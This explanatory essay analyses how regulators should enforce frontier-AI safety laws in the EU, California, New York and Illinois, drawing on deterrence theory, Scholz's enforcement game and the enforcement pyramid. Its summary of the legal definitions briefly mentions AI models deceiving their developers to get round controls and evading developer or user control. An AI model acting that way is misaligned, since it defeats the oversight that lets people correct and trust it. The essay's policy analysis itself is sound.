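# How regulators should respond when frontier AI developers break their obligations

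## What frontier developers must do and what regulators can do about breaches

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those used in chatbots and coding agents. Only a handful exist, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. For several years these firms wrote their own safety rules, and no regulator could penalise them for ignoring them. That has partly changed, because the European Union and three US states have passed laws that require frontier developers to manage severe risks. A regulator who finds a developer in breach must now choose between negotiating with the firm, warning it and taking formal enforcement action.

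A breach is a failure to meet a legal obligation. This includes a developer breaking its own published safety promises where the law makes them binding.

The US state laws cover firms based on computing power and revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" is a firm that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. The EU's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model and adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, which could cause large-scale harm.

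### The duties

The central duty in the state laws is to publish a safety framework and follow it. This document explains how the developer assesses severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) lists ten subjects that the framework must cover (full text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They include the capability thresholds at which the firm treats a model as dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the risk that a model used inside the company gets round its controls.

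The firm chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but once it has published them, failing to comply is a violation even if no one is harmed. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A drawback of this approach is that a vague framework is harder to breach than a precise one.

The EU puts the duty to assess and reduce risk directly into law. Article 55 of the AI Act, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), they must also monitor, report and address serious incidents and maintain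 adequate cybersecurity.

Providers may show compliance by following a code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, those that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has the same legal duties but must do more to prove that it meets them.

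The two sides of the Atlantic define severe risk differently. California's term is "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
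- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The European list is wider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

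Incident reporting has the tightest deadlines. A frontier developer in California has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states cut the time to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

However, the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers loss of control, and tampering with or theft of model weights, only if they lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under this definition, a model that broke into another company's servers, hurt nobody and did modest damage would probably be reportable only if it had also deceived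 its developer.

The last duty is to tell the truth. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 91* obliges providers to answer formal requests for information, and a firm stays responsible for a misleading answer even if its lawyers wrote it. Regulators depend heavily on this duty because most of what they know about a model comes from the firm that trained it. California adds a second source of information by forbidding developers to punish safety staff who report violations or serious dangers to the authorities.

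### Who enforces what

| Law | Who enforces it | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Attorney General | In effect since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
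| New York RAISE Act | Attorney General, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | In effect from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney General | Registration from 1 January 2027; frameworks and outside audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Only the European cap on fines rises with the size of the firm. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets that cap and requires a finding that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

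An amendment cut New York's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Private citizens cannot sue under the New York law, according to the firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. They cannot sue under the Illinois law either.

The Illinois law is the only one of the three state laws that requires an independent audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and give it unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor reports any material deviation from the law, and the Attorney General receives a redacted copy of the report.

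For models already on the market before August 2025, EU enforcement doesn't start until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This grace period matters little for frontier models, because firms replace them within months.

The other qualification is that a frontier developer can face daily penalties over its chatbot but only a one-off fine over the model inside it. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, where the same company makes both the product and the underlying model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a firm to keep documents and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The official text ties the daily penalty to systems, although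 an independent web guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, presents it as a sanction on model providers. For models, Article 101 grants only a power to fine, though it mentions a "periodic penalty payment" among the factors for setting an amount.

No US federal statute sets comparable duties for frontier developers. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is also voluntary, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

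Federal law could also displace the state regimes. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's separate standard as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. The United Kingdom has no binding frontier AI regime. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

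### The tools, from softest to hardest

Most of the tools below have an explicit legal basis only in the EU.

- Structured dialogue: talks that the AI Office may open with a provider before it uses certain formal powers.
- Information request: a formal demand for documents or answers, with a deadline and a notice of the fines for misleading replies.
- Model evaluation: the AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints, test the model themselves.
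- Warning: a written statement that the regulator sees a breach and will escalate if the firm does not correct it, with no penalty attached.
- Binding commitments: undertakings that the firm offers and the regulator turns into legal obligations, usually in place of further action.
- Corrective measure: a formal demand that the firm comply or reduce a risk, with a fine for refusal.
- Fine or civil penalty: a payment for a breach that the regulator or a court has established.
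- Interim measure: a temporary binding order on a preliminary finding, for cases where waiting would risk serious damage.
- Restriction, withdrawal or recall: the model leaves the market, in part or altogether.

The ranking is rough for the harshest tools, since a temporary ban can cost a firm more than a fine. It also doesn't determine the order in which a regulator should use them. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" for the AI Office, which keeps its formal powers in reserve for cases where talks fall short.

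Several of the European tools come with conditions. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it has requested is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, model weights and anything the provider's employees can reach.

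Under Article 93, which covers corrective measures, the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Those articles contain general duties such as documentation. The clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can demand mitigation of a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall requires no evaluation, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

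The Implementing Regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings if the matter is urgent and there is a *prima facie* (first-sight) finding of infringement. These measures can go as far as keeping a model off the market. A fine takes longer because the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, and steps such as an information request or an invitation to structured dialogue restart that period.

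California's officials have far fewer powers. SB 53 does not let them demand further documents, test a model, order a correction or withdraw a product. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives, and the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Officials can raise concerns with a company by phone or letter, but the statute provides no step between that and a lawsuit.

### Proportionality

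Proportionality limits all of these choices in the EU. Article 101 lists it as a principle for setting fines, and lawyers usually break it into three tests: the measure must be suited to its aim, be no harsher than the aim requires, and not impose a burden that is excessive for the breach. SB 53 has no such general principle, though it ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation.

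Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside specialists will finish testing every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks before the model goes on sale. The developer then releases a model with the tests half done. The specialists need three more weeks, and the regulator wants to keep the untested capability away from the public during that time.

A fine alone fails the test of suitability, because the firm would pay it and keep the model online. A fine might well deter the next breach, but that is a different aim, which the regulator has to justify separately. Withdrawing the model would work, but it is harsher than the aim requires if the firm can block the dangerous functions just as effectively by switching off a few features.

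Suppose no such switch exists, so withdrawal is the only measure that works. The regulator still has to weigh the burden of withdrawal against the breach. Cutting off millions of users for three weeks is probably excessive if the model is barely stronger than a predecessor that passed its tests, but probably not if early results show a large jump in hacking ability.

### Breach, seriousness and response

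Whether a developer has breached an obligation, how serious the breach is and which response fits are separate questions that need different evidence, though people arguing about enforcement often treat them as one. The first depends on the wording of the obligation and what the developer did. A developer that reports a critical safety incident to California one day after the 15-day deadline has broken the law, and nobody has to prove harm. A developer whose model has alarming abilities may have committed no breach if it assessed the risk properly, applied the safeguards it had promised and reported on time.

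Breaches vary in seriousness. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider an infringement's nature, gravity and duration, and the day-16 report would rate low on all three if the firm had simply miscounted. The choice of response also depends on other facts, such as whether the danger continues and what powers the regulator has. A grave breach that the firm ended months ago may call for a large fine but no order, while a small breach that still exposes people to risk may need an immediate order even if it doesn't merit a fine.

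A regulator cannot always settle the three in that order. The Commission can demand mitigation when an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, even if the provider has broken no rule. It can also impose an interim measure based on a prima facie finding that later turns out to be wrong.

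## Why theory says to start with persuasion and when to escalate

The European Commission's preference for talking first is supported by responsive regulation, the theory that a regulator should begin with persuasion and then escalate or relent depending on how the firm behaves. Its supporters claim that starting softly produces more compliance for the same enforcement budget, as long as the firm knows that harsher measures will follow if it cheats. This claim doesn't assume that companies are good-natured. An older economic theory of deterrence, by contrast, gives persuasion almost no role.

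### Detection times penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, set out the economist's model of law-breaking. A person commits an offence if its expected benefit is greater than what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it carries over easily to companies. The expected benefit of an offence is:

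p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the offender's gain, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. For a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average outcome, the expression simplifies to Y − p × f. If complying brings no extra profit, the firm obeys the law when p × f is greater than Y.

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $40 million by releasing a model a month early with its safety tests unfinished, and there is a one in four chance that the regulator finds out and proves it. A $100 million fine would cost the firm $25 million on average, leaving it $15 million better off for breaking the law. To make compliance more profitable, the regulator could raise the fine above $160 million, or keep it at $100 million and raise the chance of finding and proving the violation above 40%.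 California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter this firm from a single violation even if detection were certain, although bad publicity might.

For a risk-neutral firm, only the probability of detection multiplied by the fine matters, so doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of detection. Raising the fine is also much cheaper, because better detection means paying for more investigators. Taken to the limit, this would mean catching almost no violators and ruining those few with fines. But Becker noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. He also showed that offenders who enjoy taking risks respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment.

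Becker's goal in this model is to minimise the sum of the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, rather than to prevent every breach.

The model treats each offence as a separate decision, so a warning has no effect unless it changes the firm's estimate of p or f. But the AI Office and a company like OpenAI will deal with each other for years, and how the regulator handles one breach affects what the firm does about the next.

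### Scholz's enforcement game

Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) centres on this repeated contact. It models enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. The firm either complies in good faith or evades. The regulator either applies the rules flexibly, overlooking trivial violations and accepting sensible alternatives, or enforces them to the letter. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do.

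The payoffs below are the firm's, in illustrative units.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Firm evades | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The firm does best by exploiting a trusting regulator (T). It does worst when it has gone beyond the legal minimum in good faith and the regulator treats it harshly anyway (S).

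Scholz investigated two pollution cases in California that show why a regulator and a firm can both prefer cooperation to a court fight. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on changes to the production process. The changes cut hydrocarbon emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, and cost less. Scholz put the firm's costs at perhaps $2 million a year and the reduction, for illustration, at 100 tons. In another district, the two sides fought in court for years. The firm eventually installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed, its costs probably exceeded $3 million a year, and emissions fell by 75 tons at best.

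In a single encounter the firm evades, because evading earns it 5 instead of 3 if the regulator is flexible and 1 instead of 0 if the regulator is strict. The regulator reasons the same way and enforces strictly, so they end up in court. Repeated encounters can change this if the regulator plays tit for tat, starting out flexible, enforcing strictly in the round after the firm evades, and returning to flexibility once the firm complies again.

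Whether the firm goes along depends on how much it cares about the next round. Scholz calls this weight w. It combines ordinary discounting of future money with the firm's estimate of the chance that there will be another round at all, and it lies between 0 and 1. A firm that always complies against a tit-for-tat regulator earns R in every round, worth R / (1 − w) in total. It has two main ways of cheating:

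- It can evade for ever, which earns T once and P from then on. Steady compliance is at least as good if w is at least (T − R) / (T − P), which is 2/4 or 0.5.
- It can evade in one round, comply in the next while the regulator punishes it, and then evade again. This earns T, S, T, S and so on. Steady compliance is at least as good if w is at least (T − R) / (R − S), which is 2/3 or 0.67.

The weight must exceed both figures, so the threshold is 0.67. Scholz relies on a proof by the political scientist Robert Axelrod that if neither kind of cheating beats steady compliance, no other strategy does. In Scholz's pollution example, the threshold is only 0.5. He assumes a cost of capital of 20% a year, which makes the weight, w, about 0.8, and concludes that tit for tat should work on all but the most hard-pressed firms.

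Now raise T from 5 to 5.9 and leave everything else alone. The second condition becomes 2.9/3, so the threshold jumps to 0.97. A firm with a w of 0.8 stops cooperating well before that, as soon as T passes 5.4. At T = 6 the threshold reaches 1 and no firm is patient enough. (Scholz rules out such cases by assuming that two rounds of mutual cooperation are worth more to the firm than one round of T and one of S.)

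This is a serious problem when a breach could win a lead over rivals. A developer that skips a month of tests might launch first, sign up the biggest customers and use the revenue to train its next model. All of these gains count towards T. The lead could also reduce w, if the firm expects to be too far ahead to care by the time the regulator reacts. Scholz shows that an expected change in the rules can weaken cooperation before the change arrives, so the prospect of a federal law that displaces the state regimes could reduce w too. Firms at the back of the race also pose a risk, since Scholz cites research in which firms that had fallen behind their peers were the most likely to break the law.

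A regulator can still lower the threshold or raise w in several ways. The most obvious is to shrink T, for example by making the firm withdraw whatever it released early. Another is to discover breaches faster. Scholz represents a regulator's uncertainty as a longer round, because the regulator cannot respond until it knows what the firm did. If w is 0.8 over one year, it is 0.64 over two, which is below the 0.67 that the illustrative game requires, so a regulator in that game that took two years to discover a breach would lose the firm's cooperation just by being slow.

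The regulator can also widen the gap between how it treats cooperative and evasive firms. In Scholz's hypothetical workplace-safety example, the threshold starts at 0.67. It falls to 0.23 if flexible treatment saves firms 10% of their compliance costs, or to 0.24 if the regulator instead reduces a $1,000 penalty for cooperative firms. The discount matters more than the size of the penalty, because in this model adding the same fine to every outcome doesn't change the incentive to cooperate.

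However, a regulator can ask for too much. As it raises the standard it expects from firms in return for flexibility, the threshold for cooperation rises too, until cooperation is no longer worthwhile.

The regulator must also be willing to adjust its response to the firm's conduct, and Scholz does not take this for granted. An agency that politicians reward for leniency may always be flexible, in which case the firm does best by always evading. If campaigners punish the agency for any sign of compromise, it may always be strict, and then firms have no reason to do more than the minimum.

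### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, also recommend tit for tat, but only partly for Scholz's reasons. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspections in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. He found that managers sometimes cared about money and sometimes about their professional duties, their reputation or obeying the law, and that the same person could switch between these from one meeting to the next. Managers who are thinking about money will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. But a regulator that mostly punishes will spend its budget on litigation and insult the managers who were trying to do the right thing, some of whom will stop trying.

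Their solution is the enforcement pyramid, a ladder of measures with persuasion at the wide base and the harshest sanction at the narrow top. Their example runs, from the bottom:

- persuasion
- a warning letter
- a civil penalty
- criminal prosecution
- suspension of the firm's licence
- permanent loss of the licence

The width of each layer represents how often the regulator uses it. The measures vary by industry. Neither EU nor state law requires frontier developers to hold a licence, so the European equivalent of the top two layers is restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

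Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid make persuasion at the base work, because a firm deciding whether to cooperate considers where refusal would eventually lead. The harsher the final sanction, the more disputes the two sides settle through persuasion and the less often the regulator has to escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite call a regulator with huge powers that it hardly ever uses a "benign big gun".

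A harsh final sanction is not enough. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. It can't do that over a minor breach, because the public and politicians wouldn't accept it, and the station knows this. So a very severe law can go largely unenforced. A regulator needs a penalty to match each level of seriousness, so that it always has a next step it can justify.

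The EU has a fairly complete enforcement pyramid by this standard, at least on paper. California's has no step between informal contact and a lawsuit, and no really severe sanction at the top.

A regulator whose toughest penalties are weak can bluff for a while. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a study of British water pollution inspectors who, because courts imposed tiny fines, stressed the humiliation of a court appearance and tried to make prosecution look inevitable for anyone who held out. But a single firm with good lawyers can call the bluff, and the rest of the industry will hear about it. Sometimes the regulator undermines itself, as in 1987, when the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal called his own agency a toothless tiger and newspapers put it in their headlines.

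Even a regulator with real power should mostly avoid mentioning it. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who has honestly misunderstood a deduction. He resists if the auditor treats him as a cheat and threatens a penalty, but apologises and pays if the auditor assumes he made a mistake. They support this with psychological experiments, largely on children and students, in which heavy rewards and punishments secured obedience in the short run but weakened people's own motivation to behave well. How far this applies to a corporation with a legal department is debatable. They criticise the US workplace safety agency, which in their view annoyed firms with constant petty fines but didn't frighten them because it had no large sanction in reserve.

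Escalation also has to leave the firm worse off. Ayres and Braithwaite take this point from the political scientists Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin, who showed in 1985 that if a regulator negotiates over every breach, a rational firm may hold out even when complying would be cheaper than the penalty. Holding out postpones the cost and may win the firm concessions. The remedy is to increase penalties and inspections the longer the firm resists.

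Ayres and Braithwaite add a similar pyramid for whole industries, which starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed government rules and automatic punishment. One step above the base is what they call enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the government approves them, then enforces them if the firm fails to. SB 53 comes close to this, but the government does not approve the developers' frameworks. If those frameworks turn out to be vague or the firms ignore them, then under their theory legislators should move up the pyramid and write the safeguards themselves.

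### Matching the response to the firm

The layers correspond roughly to different reasons for breaking the rules. A firm that wants to comply has made a mistake or read the obligation differently. An explanation and a deadline for fixing the problem should be enough for this firm, and a fine may do harm.

A calculating firm complies when compliance is more profitable than breaking the rules. It belongs in the middle of the pyramid, where Becker's model applies and the regulator needs penalties that exceed the gain from a violation. Persuasion will get little from this firm except promises, though a warning may work if the firm believes the regulator will take the next step.

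An incapable firm would comply if it could, but it lacks the staff, systems or competence, and penalties don't fix that. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest persuading its managers to accept outside advice. If the firm still cannot operate safely, or if it irrationally resists whatever the penalty, they turn to incapacitation, which means removing its ability to cause the harm. They would use the same remedy for an offence so profitable that no realistic penalty could deter it. For a frontier developer, this could mean keeping a model off the market until somebody competent has secured it.

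Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. He thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. This was his impression rather than a measurement, and it concerned ordinary businesses in wartime. But it explains why a regulator has to punish cheats even if it mainly wants to keep everyone else cooperating.

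People within the same company can also differ in how willing they are to comply. Braithwaite watched mine safety directors and nursing managers take inspectors aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask them to insist on repairs. A safety team at an AI company could be in the same position. If the regulator treats the whole company as an enemy, it may lose the help of people who would have told it where to look. But there is no point in their telling the regulator anything unless it has some power over their bosses.

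### Stepping down again

The pyramid theory depends as much on de-escalation as on escalation, though most discussion of it is about escalation. When a firm corrects a breach, the regulator should return to flexible treatment fairly quickly, because otherwise the firm has less reason to correct it.

Scholz's game shows when returning to compliance is worthwhile for a firm. A firm that evaded in the last round faces strict enforcement in this one, whatever it does. If it keeps evading, it gets P. If it complies, it gets S, which is worse, and then R in later rounds. Returning to compliance is at least as good as evading forever if w is at least (P − S) / (R − S), or 0.33 with the illustrative payoffs. If the regulator demanded so much of a returning firm that S fell to −6, this threshold would rise to 0.78, and many firms would rather keep evading. Scholz makes a similar objection to permanent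 blacklists. They discourage occasional cheating by firms with a clean record, but a firm already on the list can't get off it and may as well keep cheating.

Ayres and Braithwaite also reject punishing a firm several times over for each breach. When both sides retaliate, this leads to escalating retaliation, and they worry that punishing companies that now obey the law will make the regulator look illegitimate. They prefer to let a firm shorten its punishment by cooperating with it. For instance, the US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded the brokerage E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf to pay for independent lawyers, who investigated the companies' misconduct and published reports on it. This left the Commission's staff free for other cases.

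The regulator can end the strict treatment when the firm complies but keep a record of the breach, so that a second breach of the same kind starts further up the pyramid. A developer that has already used three months of friendly talks to finish a launch shouldn't get another three months when it repeats the breach.

### How good is the evidence?

The evidence supports parts of the theory better than the whole. Tit for tat did well in Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which game theorists submitted programs that played one another for about 200 rounds. Scholz reports that experiments with human subjects generally found it effective too. But each program had exact information about its opponent's last move. Regulators often don't know exactly what a company has just done, and Scholz expects uncertainty, among other things, to weaken cooperation.

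The nursing-home research consisted of interviews and direct observation of inspections in Australia and the United States. Ayres and Braithwaite report that even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, profit-making homes often agreed to expensive improvements, explaining that the law required them or that the inspector was right about what residents needed. This is decent evidence that willing firms exist. It can't show how common they are, as Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge, and it doesn't compare homes under responsive regulation with similar homes under other kinds of regulation. Staff who see their residents every day may also feel a stronger duty to them than engineers feel to people they will never meet.

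The evidence for the benign big gun is weaker. A statistical study grouped 96 Australian regulators by behavior and found one group, including the central bank and the drug regulator, that had enormous powers but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency may rarely use its powers because companies fear them and comply, or because it has stopped trying to enforce the rules.

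There is better evidence that firms watch what happens to others. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that fining one plant made the regulator more credible to all the plants in its jurisdiction, and that the others responded nearly as strongly as the fined plant. This fits the idea that occasional visible punishment supports persuasion elsewhere. It fits Becker's model equally well, since seeing a neighbour fined should raise any firm's estimate of p, so it doesn't help much in choosing between the two. It does suggest that a regulator that settles every case in private loses some of the effect on other firms.

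Few researchers have tested the theory as a whole. Nielsen and Parker (2009) noted this gap in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, though they also pointed out that substantial evidence supports the theory's ideals. Testing it is hard partly because people mean different things by it. Nielsen and Parker distinguish a "tit for tat" version from a "restorative justice" version, which puts more weight on dialogue and repairing the harm. A regulator could follow one and not the other, so a result about escalating penalties may provide little evidence about the value of dialogue.

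*Responsive regulation in practice* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020), which introduces a review of international research from Victoria University of Wellington, reports that it is still not known whether responsive regulation does better on average than the alternatives, or in what circumstances it works best. Regulators have nonetheless used it widely. Starting with persuasion is therefore a reasonable default for a regulator of frontier AI, but the regulator should be ready to drop it when the facts of a case favor a different response.

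### When regulators misread firms

Under responsive regulation, officials must judge whether a firm is cooperating, and they may be bad at it. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, used observations, interviews and a survey to check three of the theory's assumptions and found problems with all three. Inspectors used different enforcement styles in comparable cases, they faced obstacles to using the most suitable style, and businesses tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended to be.

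Defenders have a fairly good answer to the first of these problems. The regulator doesn't need to diagnose firms in advance, because it can mostly sort them by how they respond. It makes the same opening request of every firm and escalates only against those that stall. This requires a clear test of compliance, such as whether the firm delivered a document or switched off a feature by a certain date. A firm's tone in meetings is a poor substitute, since a calculating firm can hire lawyers who seem cooperative. Written criteria for escalation would also make officials' decisions more consistent.

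Misperception by firms is harder to deal with. If a company takes a friendly inquiry as a threat, it becomes defensive, as it would if punished, but is not deterred. Telling the company plainly which stage the talks have reached would help a bit. But trust also depends on whether the company thinks the rule is fair. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, hypothesises that tit for tat is likely to succeed only where regulators can keep the law in line with what people regard as morally right. If a developer considers a reporting rule pointless, it may see a penalty for breaking it as harassment rather than a fair response to cheating. If correct, the hypothesis would explain why the same escalation calms one firm and enrages another.

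### When one breach is too many

Tit for tat lets every firm cheat once before the regulator responds. Scholz regards this as a small loss because it lasts only one round. That is fine for hydrocarbon emissions, where a bad year does limited damage and the next year can be better, but it is much less attractive if the first breach could contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

Even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh the savings from persuasion. Suppose a month of talks would save the firm and the regulator $5 million in legal costs but leave a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, twice the saving, without counting losses that money can't replace. After a catastrophe, the regulator may also have no later chance to penalize the firm.

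The theory can accommodate some of this. It doesn't set how long each step should last, so a regulator could allow 24 hours for persuasion instead of a month. Ayres and Braithwaite also accept that persuasion will fail with a profit-driven firm in a one-off encounter, and they reserve incapacitation for cases where deterrence can't work. They describe responsiveness as an attitude rather than a fixed programme, so a regulator could skip steps in an emergency.

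But under the same theory, skipping steps can discourage firms from cooperating. Consider a developer that discovers a dangerous fault, reports it within the deadline and immediately receives a large fine and an order to take the model down. It cooperated and got the sucker's payoff. Next time it may be slower to classify a fault as an incident. The regulator can limit this damage by ordering the model offline immediately because the danger is urgent, then counting the firm's honesty in its favour when setting penalties later. This preserves the lenient treatment of cooperative firms that Scholz's game depends on, though the firm still loses the revenue.

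### Beyond the attitude of the firm

In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2007) agree that regulators should respond to a firm's attitude, but argue that they should also respond to how firms operate and think, the regulator's institutional setting, the performance of the whole regime, the different logics of regulatory tools, and changes in any of these. In a working paper that draws on research at the UK's environment department, they also note some practical obstacles (Black and Baldwin 2007). Objectives are often unclear, legal powers may be limited, and several regulators may share the job and struggle to coordinate.

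Tit for tat works when a firm can connect a regulator's response to its own behaviour, which is harder when several regulators act without coordinating. Scholz's basic game has one regulator, but a large frontier AI developer may soon answer to the AI Office and three state attorneys general about the same model. It could be open with one and obstructive with another. If California sues over a breach that the firm disclosed voluntarily to the AI Office, the firm will be less open with the AI Office next time, even though the Office did nothing wrong.

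Persuasion and fines can also interfere with each other. Persuasion works best when engineers speak freely, but a firm that expects the regulator to use everything it says against it will send lawyers. A fine requires evidence that survives a challenge in court, and a regulator that promises not to use anything said in the talks may have none. Moving from persuasion to fines therefore takes preparation, even though they are neighbouring layers of the pyramid, and an official who starts gathering formal evidence only after talks have failed will lose months.

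Assessing the regime's performance means checking whether it reduces the danger at all. Every developer might follow its framework fully while the frameworks omit an important risk. A regulator that looked only at each firm's attitude would find nothing to escalate, because no firm would be in breach. The fault would lie with the rules, and in California the legislature, not the Attorney General, would have to correct them.

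Baldwin and Black's emphasis on change matters especially in an industry that replaces its main products within months. A developer may cooperate sincerely for two years, then fall behind a competitor and be several times more tempted to cut corners on its next release than it was on the last. The regulator's impression of the firm would then be out of date, and the penalty that used to deter it would no longer be enough.

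Baldwin and Black's approach is demanding. Tit for tat is simple enough for a firm to recognise and predict, which Scholz counts among its strengths. A regulator that weighs the firm's culture, its own institutional position, the overall performance of the regime and the interaction of its tools may reach a better decision, but the firm will find it harder to predict the consequences of a breach. One compromise is to use Baldwin and Black's list when designing the pyramid and reviewing it, perhaps once a year, while keeping the rules for moving up and down it simple enough that a firm can work them out before deciding whether to comply.

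## What changes when the regulated firms are few, large and rich

Responsive regulation grew out of research on coal mines, nursing homes and factories, where inspectors deal with many fairly small businesses. Frontier AI has far fewer firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that three to six are close enough to the frontier to pose catastrophic risks. These firms have far more money than their regulators, and some have a powerful government behind them. Some of these differences favour softer enforcement and others harder.

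### Small numbers

A regulator that oversees only six firms can get to know all of them, including their safety teams and how they behave under pressure. Scholz's repeated game works best here, because both sides expect to deal with each other again. A regulator with few firms therefore has more reason to start with persuasion.

Leniency towards one firm has wider consequences when a regulator oversees only a few. If the AI Office gave one developer six extra weeks to finish a risk assessment, the others would soon ask for the same. It couldn't hide the concession in an anonymous summary, since everyone in the industry would recognise the company.

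Each penalty also has more effect when there are few firms. Shimshack and Ward found that fining one plant affected others nearby, and the whole industry would notice a fine on one frontier developer. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that lobbied the Commission to use its new powers, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". The AI Office may therefore want to finish one clear case early, even if it handles most breaches through talks.

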